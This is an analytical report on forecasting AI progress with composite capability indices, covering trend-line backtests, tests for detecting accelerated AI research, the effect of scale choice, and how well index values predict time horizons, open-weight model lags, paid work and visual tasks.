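The two rates agree partly by chance, because the earlier one averages a slow period and a fast one. When Ho and colleagues allowed their line to bend once, it fit best with the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year (about 8 index points) before then and 0.689 (about 16 points) afterward. Epoch AI's separate line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year.

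Newer models have since overtaken all of these lines. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 174 two days later. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Extending each line to the day of Fable 5.2's release gives:

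| Line | Points a year | Value on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models up to February 2025 | 6 | 146 |
| Ho and colleagues, average rate, starting from GPT-5 | 13 | 166 |
| Ho and colleagues, rate after April 2024, starting from GPT-5 | 16 | 171 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models up to June 2026 | 14 | 168 |
| Actual score of Claude Fable 5.2 | | 174 |

Fable 5.2's score was about seven months ahead of the average rate from late 2025 and about five months ahead of the line from September 2026. Seven months is a moderate error for a forecast more than a year old. A forecast that assumed the pace of the non-reasoning models would continue would have been off by 28 points.

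Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the trend line, and for the usual scatter of records around that line. For 9 November it ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at its upper edge. About one record in 20 should land above a well-calibrated interval, so a single high score is weak evidence of a faster trend. The near-tie with GPT-6.2 Astra makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 scored high by luck.

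How the trend looks also depends on when it is checked. At the start of September 2026, the best score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, nearly 3 points below the line, so progress could have seemed to be slowing. Ten weeks later, the best score was 6 points above the line.

Refitting the index can also shift its scale after a forecast is made but before the outcome is known. By September 2026, o3's value had risen from 144 to 147, a change as large as two or three months of progress. To score a forecast properly, a forecaster should either recalculate the old trend with the new fit or keep a copy of the old fit and place the new models on its scale.

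The choice of benchmarks affects the rate less. Ho and colleagues recalculated it with 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tested whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks inflates the scores. Using only recent benchmarks, they estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 index points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this is not clear evidence of inflation, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

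### Forecasting from September 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which they fitted a line to the record-setting models available at the start of September 2024, extended it by a year, and compared it with the actual scores. The line was slightly too low. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that month.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on where the trend line begins. On the index values that Epoch AI published in September 2026, a line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year. It reaches 131 in August 2025, 19 points below the 150 that GPT-5 scored that month. If the line starts instead with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 16 points lower, it rises by 9 points a year and reaches 140, which is still 10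 points too low.

A longer history doesn't solve this problem. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, and their forecast for October 2028 fell from about 4.4 units to 3.8, or from roughly 192 index points to 177. By November 2026, almost two years before the forecast date, the best models were within about 3 points of 177.

This backtest covers only the first link, predicting the index from the date, so it doesn't show whether a given index value still represented the same mix of skills.

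### From release date to benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks for the start of 2026.

Their method has two steps. They first predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date. Elo ratings come from chess, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a user's vote. They then predict the benchmark score from the rating:

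rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve over time, the same shape Pimpale and colleagues would get by predicting the score directly from the date. Predicting the rating first can therefore help only by improving the estimates of the curve's parameters. They fit the first equation to the few record-setting models, but they can fit the second to every model that has both a rating and a score.

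They compared six versions of the method on 38 models from an open leaderboard with six benchmarks. After sorting the models by release date into four groups, they fitted each version on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

| Starting point | Direct prediction | Through Elo rating | Through first principal component |
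|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The most accurate version used a composite, the first principal component of the benchmark scores. This is direct evidence that a composite can improve forecasts for specific dates, but it comes from few models, and some of the test periods were only two months long. For their actual forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings instead, because almost every leading model has one, while many lack the necessary benchmark scores.

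The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software for using tools, and 62% with the best public system. They therefore made a low and a high forecast where they had the data:

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software | Predicted date of a strong result (95% interval) |
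|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

(The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best software.)

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high. At the start of 2026, the Claude record was 80.9%, held by Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The software website CodingFleet lists the next Claude records as 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9%, so a model passed 90% in 2026, well inside the interval.

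The shortfall in January doesn't necessarily mean that models were less capable than Pimpale and colleagues expected. Faulty tasks limit a model that hasn't seen the benchmark's tasks before to a score of about 84%, but their S-curve rises to 100%, and their forecast of 87% was above that limit. Their low forecast of 54% is harder to check against published records because it applies to models run with simple software that stops after 50 messages.

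On Cybench, the forecast was too low. An S-curve from 66% in January to 90% in December would put the forecast for April 2026 at about 75%. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview from that month, Anthropic reports that the model solved all 35 challenges tested in every one of ten attempts. Anthropic left out the benchmark's other five challenges for technical reasons, but even if the model had failed all five, its score would have been 87.5%.

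Both forecasts use the same line to predict Elo rating from date, so an error in that line alone should have pushed both in the same direction. At least one of the curves that convert ratings to scores must also have been wrong. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer, which would make the forecasts too low. That could explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not the error in the SWE-bench Verified forecast.

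To check the RE-Bench forecast fairly, someone would have to test a model from January 2026 under the same conditions as the original data. The interval for reaching expert level spans almost eight years, so few results could contradict it.

### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the index should climb faster. Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect this acceleration, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer.

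In a typical simulation, the researchers created 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder and 600 models spread over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and set the rate of progress to double at the start of 2027. They then estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and compared the slopes on either side. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one.

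With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were not much easier to spot than a doubling.

However, in simulations with no acceleration, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the rate of progress doubles in 10 out of 100 periods and the method catches all 10. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

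The simulations are also easier than reality because every simulated model has a single capability, as the formula assumes, and the acceleration starts on a definite date. Ho and colleagues note in a summary of their work that real accelerations may be more gradual and may need other methods.

On the real data, the slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the slope before it, just under the researchers' threshold of 2. If applied strictly, the rule would have missed the largest change of pace in the data. A lower threshold would have detected the change but also produced even more false alarms.

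### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic applies this kind of test to the AECI, the version of the index it uses in its safety decisions, and introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

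To check whether its models' pace of improvement has changed, Anthropic keeps only the models that beat its previous best score, fits one line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier slope. It repeats this with the change in slope placed at each of the three models before the newest. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

One model can produce such a wide range. Suppose, for example, that five successive record-setting models, released at equal intervals, score 140, 144, 148, 152 and 160. Each gain is 4 points except the last, which is 8.

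| Later line starts at | Later slope (points per release) | Ratio to the earlier slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth model (152) | 8 | 2.0 |
| Third model (148) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Second model (144) | 5.2 | 1.3 |

If noise had raised the newest model's score by 4 points, there would be no acceleration. Noise of that size is realistic, especially for the strongest models. Anthropic notes that most of its benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

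Anthropic checked the ratio by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a jump at first. It concluded that the upward bend was real but that its size varied considerably with the data and method.

The index can't show what caused the bend. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress:

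- Interviews with the staff involved traced the identifiable gains to human research done without much help from AI.
- The bend reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to later models.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimates that the overall speed-up was below twofold.
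- Several early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out on inspection to describe smaller ones.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges they are the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are sensitive. Outsiders can use public scores to check part of the calculation, but they mostly have to trust the company about the cause.

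In July 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), while Claude Mythos 5 had 161.3. Both scores are above the line that Anthropic's models followed before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic saw no further change of slope. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the ratio because the model was not clearly better than Mythos 5. Including it would probably have lowered the ratio, because Opus 5 came out later with almost the same score.

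Later models' scores can keep rising at a faster rate without accelerating further. A lasting acceleration would then trigger only one alarm, and the safety decision would depend on whether Anthropic had identified the cause correctly the first time.

### Does the bend depend on the scale?

These comparisons of slopes all assume that the index is linear. Epoch AI says that a slope of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but that a change from 6 to 14 indicates faster progress. Critics of the index's units would reject even that inference, because numbering the scale differently can change whether a trend bends.

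Suppose the best models in five successive years score 120, 126, 132, 146 and 160. Progress appears to speed up after the third year, from 6 points a year to 14. But if we renumber the scale so that every 7 points above 132 count as 3, the same models score 120, 126, 132, 138 and 144, and progress is steady. If we also redraw each benchmark's curve to match the new numbers, the predicted benchmark scores stay the same, so no set of benchmark scores could prove the new numbering wrong.

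The main argument for the original scale is that it keeps the curves simple. A single smooth formula works for every benchmark on that scale. On the new scale, every benchmark's curve would have to become more than twice as steep at 132, whatever the benchmark tested. This is a good reason to prefer the original scale, but its strength depends on how firmly the data support the formula.

Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which a benchmark's expected score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays there. It fitted about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), and the two did similarly well at predicting scores left out of the fit. The data therefore don't clearly favour either shape, but the choice can change the estimated distances between models. On a single benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 73% to 88% are both gains of 10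 points under the S-curve. Under the straight line, the second gain is only about two-thirds as large as the first. These differences should partly cancel out when many benchmarks of different difficulty overlap.

The choice of scale can also change a forecast. Suppose the best score on the index was 150 last year and is 164 now. A straight line through these scores gives 178 next year. On a scale that starts at 1 for a score of 150 and doubles with every 10 index points, the two scores become 1 and 2.64. A straight line then gives 4.28, which converts back to 171 on the index. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.1, the first forecast implies a score of 57% and the second a score of 40%.

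Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the index's history, including a straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It used each curve to predict later models' scores from earlier ones, and judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Testing different curves on one scale is largely equivalent to testing straight lines on different scales. For example, if the index grows exponentially above some baseline, the logarithm of its distance from that baseline follows a straight line.

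Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: its index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the first three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line did clearly worse on these three measures, so the acceleration is less likely to be a quirk of one scale.

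WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

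The choice of curves also favoured acceleration. Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to bend upwards but not downwards, so only those made of two or more straight lines could show a slowdown. The eight options did not include a curve that gradually levels off, like the one implied by the doubling scale.

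## Does the index predict abilities it does not sample?

Forecasters mostly want to know how well future models will do on tasks that are not in the index. Tests so far suggest that a composite score roughly predicts performance on these tasks. The errors grow when the task is unlike those in the index, or when developers have trained the models differently.

### From index values to hours of work

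To convert capability into METR's time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The line is equivalent to

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's scale, and the horizon is in minutes. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 5.20 and the horizon is 181 minutes. For GPT-4, C is 1.60 and the horizon is just under four minutes. The horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in C, or about 4.5 points on the public index.

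The line's R² of 0.85 applies to the logarithm of the horizon. If the models' capabilities had a standard deviation of 0.4 units, its predictions of the horizon would typically be off by a factor of about 1.9, so GPT-5's horizon could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6 hours.

Most single benchmarks did worse than the index. Ho and colleagues report that 20 of their 38 benchmarks shared too few models with METR's data for a comparison, and that the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than giving every model the average horizon, even though METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming. Six benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models. The index had about twice as many, which left only about ten for checking its predictions.

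### Beyond the fitted range

Three years of progress at 0.55 units a year would take the best models from 2.65 to 4.30. The formula then gives a horizon of about 80,000 minutes, or 1,330 hours.

Ho and colleagues' own forecast was 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives both ends of the interval if capability grows by 0.45 or 0.67 units a year and a week has 168 hours, but it does not give the central figure. A capability of 4.30 gives 7.9 weeks, and the paper's rounded value of 4.4 gives 11.4. To get 17 weeks, capability would have to be 4.51. A smaller mismatch is that the main text puts the horizon's doubling time at about five months, while a footnote and the formula both give four.

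The unit matters even more than these slips. The forecast's 7.9 weeks are 168-hour weeks, equal to about 33 weeks of full-time work, so it is safer to quote the forecast in hours.

A small error in the slope also grows quickly outside the range of the data. Suppose the models used in the fit were centred on a capability of 2.0, so that the line is most reliable there, and that the true slope is 10% lower or higher than 3.69:

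| | Capability | Slope 10% lower | Fitted slope | Slope 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (174 on the public index) | 3.66 | 68 hours | 125 hours | 231 hours |
| Forecast for October 2028 | 4.30 | 569 hours | 1,330 hours | 3,108 hours |

The highest estimate is 1.6 times the lowest for GPT-5 and 5.5 times the lowest for 2028. An error of 10% is plausible, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the first version of METR's measurements, and Costa's comparison of the two versions implies that the slope would be about 20% steeper on the newer one.

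Newer models could provide a better test, because the formula dates from 2025. But the index now includes METR's time horizons, so someone would first have to refit the index without them.

### Leaving a benchmark out

Capability and time horizon have both risen with release date, so date alone might explain much of the fit. Zhu ran a prediction test on other tasks and included release date as an alternative predictor.

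The targets were the four economic benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's data. GDPval consists of professional assignments, Terminal-Bench v2.1 of tasks on a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking of conversations in which a model has to use software tools. Zhu predicted each one as follows:

1. Remove the target from the table of 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations.
2. Divide the configurations into five groups, and use four of them to learn how the remaining 11 benchmarks predict the target.
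3. Predict the target for the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.

Zhu also re-estimated the factors each time from the four training groups alone, so no information about the fifth could leak into them. The best results for each kind of predictor, averaged over the four targets, were:

| Predictor | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
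| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Mean of the other 11 scores | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| First rotated factor alone | 11% | 0.95 |

The plain mean predicted far better than date and scale, which is good evidence that a composite contains more than a time trend. Three factors predicted slightly better than the mean, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This gain is statistically clear but small in practice. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would fall from about 9.5 points to 8.7.

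That gain is measured against the mean of the other scores. The first rotated factor would have been a much weaker baseline because rotation divides general capability among three correlated factors, and the first is no longer an overall score. The gain would have been about 0.7 if measured against that factor.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. Zhu found a gain with two kinds of linear regression but a loss with random forests and gradient boosting, which use decision trees to sort models into groups by cut-off values. The tree methods were less accurate whichever predictor they used, so the linear result deserves more weight. But 96 configurations are too few to conclude that three numbers always predict better than one.

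The more important limit for forecasters is that the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors. For example, GDPval scores were predicted partly from Terminal-Bench scores. Zhu notes that removing all four at once would be a sharper test. The result therefore supports using a composite to predict a new benchmark that resembles some of those it already contains. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of tasks, and none about later models, because all the data come from one day in July 2026.

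### Tasks that are easy for people

Epoch's formula implies that, of any two test-takers, the one with the higher capability should have the higher expected score on every benchmark. Models often depart from this pattern in small ways, as "Claudiness" shows, but the pattern fails completely in comparisons between models and people.

Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and near chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the opposite. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people without training in the subject scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. Any index score given to these people would badly mispredict their results on either the puzzles or the science questions.

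A version of the index that also tests people avoids the contradiction by using four scales. In late August 2026, the best models scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On agentic work, they were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but still below experts. If the trend continues, they would pass experts in the subject in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. A forecast of when AI will reach "expert level" could therefore be off by years, depending on the ability.

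These placements are uncertain. Only 6% of the table's cells had scores, and the fit did not produce a single solution until its builders assumed an order for the human groups and improvement from one release to the next. Even then, four of ten runs reached a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. Leading models' position on scientific knowledge may also reflect broad recall more than the ability to do research. But the four scales predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

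*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests directly for weaknesses of this kind. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants in only 86% of families.

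Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer also helped much less with images than with text and symbols. This matters for forecasts because reasoning models drove much of the index's rise after 2024, and gains from longer reasoning should improve mathematics scores more than visual perception.

The benchmark can't show how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong and the failure would seem absurd to people. The leading models' high scores on a single try also suggest that the gap is closing. The share of families on which a model was consistently right ranged from 19% to 92%. A composite would probably predict a good part of that range, since the group includes both small, fast models and the largest ones.

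Factor analysis can't detect weaknesses that all models share, and many visual failures seem to be shared. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual questions to perception, 41% to inferring something not shown, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically about 80% of those models failed for the same reason.

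However, adding a single "vision" scale would not settle the matter, because it would have the same problem as the general index on a smaller scale. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat people at judging which objects were closer together or further to the left (94% against 87%), and by more at judging whether objects were within a given distance (86% against 71%). People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of them, and Qwen-3.8-Max in five.

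### Open-weight models

If a composite captured everything important, a model that trails by three months overall should trail by about three months on any particular ability. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a useful test because they are often trained differently. Many of the best come from China. Their developers are widely believed to train them partly on the output of stronger American models, although several deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

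The lag depends on the measure:

- On general capability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, using scores from Artificial Analysis. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- On Epoch's own index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, as Epoch AI reports.
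- On METR's time horizons, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months.
- On cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Tom's Hardware describes this as a comparison of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5.

The first and last figures concern different models and were published more than a month apart, and each measure calculates lag differently. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that open-weight models are about three months worse at cybersecurity than their general scores imply. CAISI's results for the earlier GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, since the American model it matched on cyber tasks was newer than the one it matched overall.

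A comparison within one study is more convincing. *How far behind are open models?* collected results from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may have prepared open models for the public tests, which would make the models look a few months more advanced than they are. Or the private tests may cover things that open models do badly. The study has only about 110 scores in total, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

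Users suspected something similar of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, but few people had been able to try it yet.

Changing the tests can also change the gap between open and closed models. At the start of September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Mozilla. By late November, after a change of method, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Some of this 18-point gap comes from newer closed models and some from the new tests, but the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

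Even on a fixed scale, a gap in points does not convert neatly into time. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at four months, which corresponds to 8 index points. At the usual 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the best score rises in jumps. Just after a large jump, an open model can be many points behind the leader even though a closed model reached the open model's level only recently.

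### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, set by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects, and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%.

Epoch's index ranks GPT-5.5 (about 158) and Fable 5 (162.5) in the right order on freelance work. Predicting the next score is harder. An S-curve through these two results has a slope of 0.23 and predicts that a model at 174, the level of Claude Fable 5.2, would complete 74% of projects. But both index values have error margins of several points. If the true gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were 7 points instead of 4.5, the slope would be 0.15 and the forecast 52%. Two data points also can't confirm the curve's assumptions that every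 project can be completed and that success at freelance work depends only on general capability.

Models with nearly equal index values, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, can also differ a lot on professional tasks. In OpenAI's own results, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra led Fable by 5.5 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional assignments, which is consistent with their similar index values. But on legal assignments, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they may not be typical.

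The scoring rule could explain part of the legal result. A submission with one material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. Suppose an assignment contains ten points that must all be right. A model that gets each point right 95% of the time would pass 60% of assignments, compared with 28% for a model that gets each point right 88% of the time. A modest difference in reliability can double the pass rate, and a forecaster who knows only the index cannot see that difference in advance.

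Robot control scores depart further from what the index predicts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, in which a model operates a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra scores 29.8%, but is only 5 points lower on Epoch's index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 5 index points ahead of GPT-6 Astra would score about 41%. Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 27.6%, so this ability improved abruptly within one family of models.

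Some of what users want from a model is difficult to score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. His evidence is impressions rather than measurements. Benchmarks would tend to miss this fault because they usually state exactly what the model has to do.

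Other complaints about new models are consistent with the index. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but worth using for long or difficult tasks. The S-curve predicts a similar pattern for any two strong models. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 164 to 174 on the index would increase the success rate from 97% to 99% on tasks of difficulty 130, which few users would notice, and from 25% to 48% on tasks of difficulty 175.
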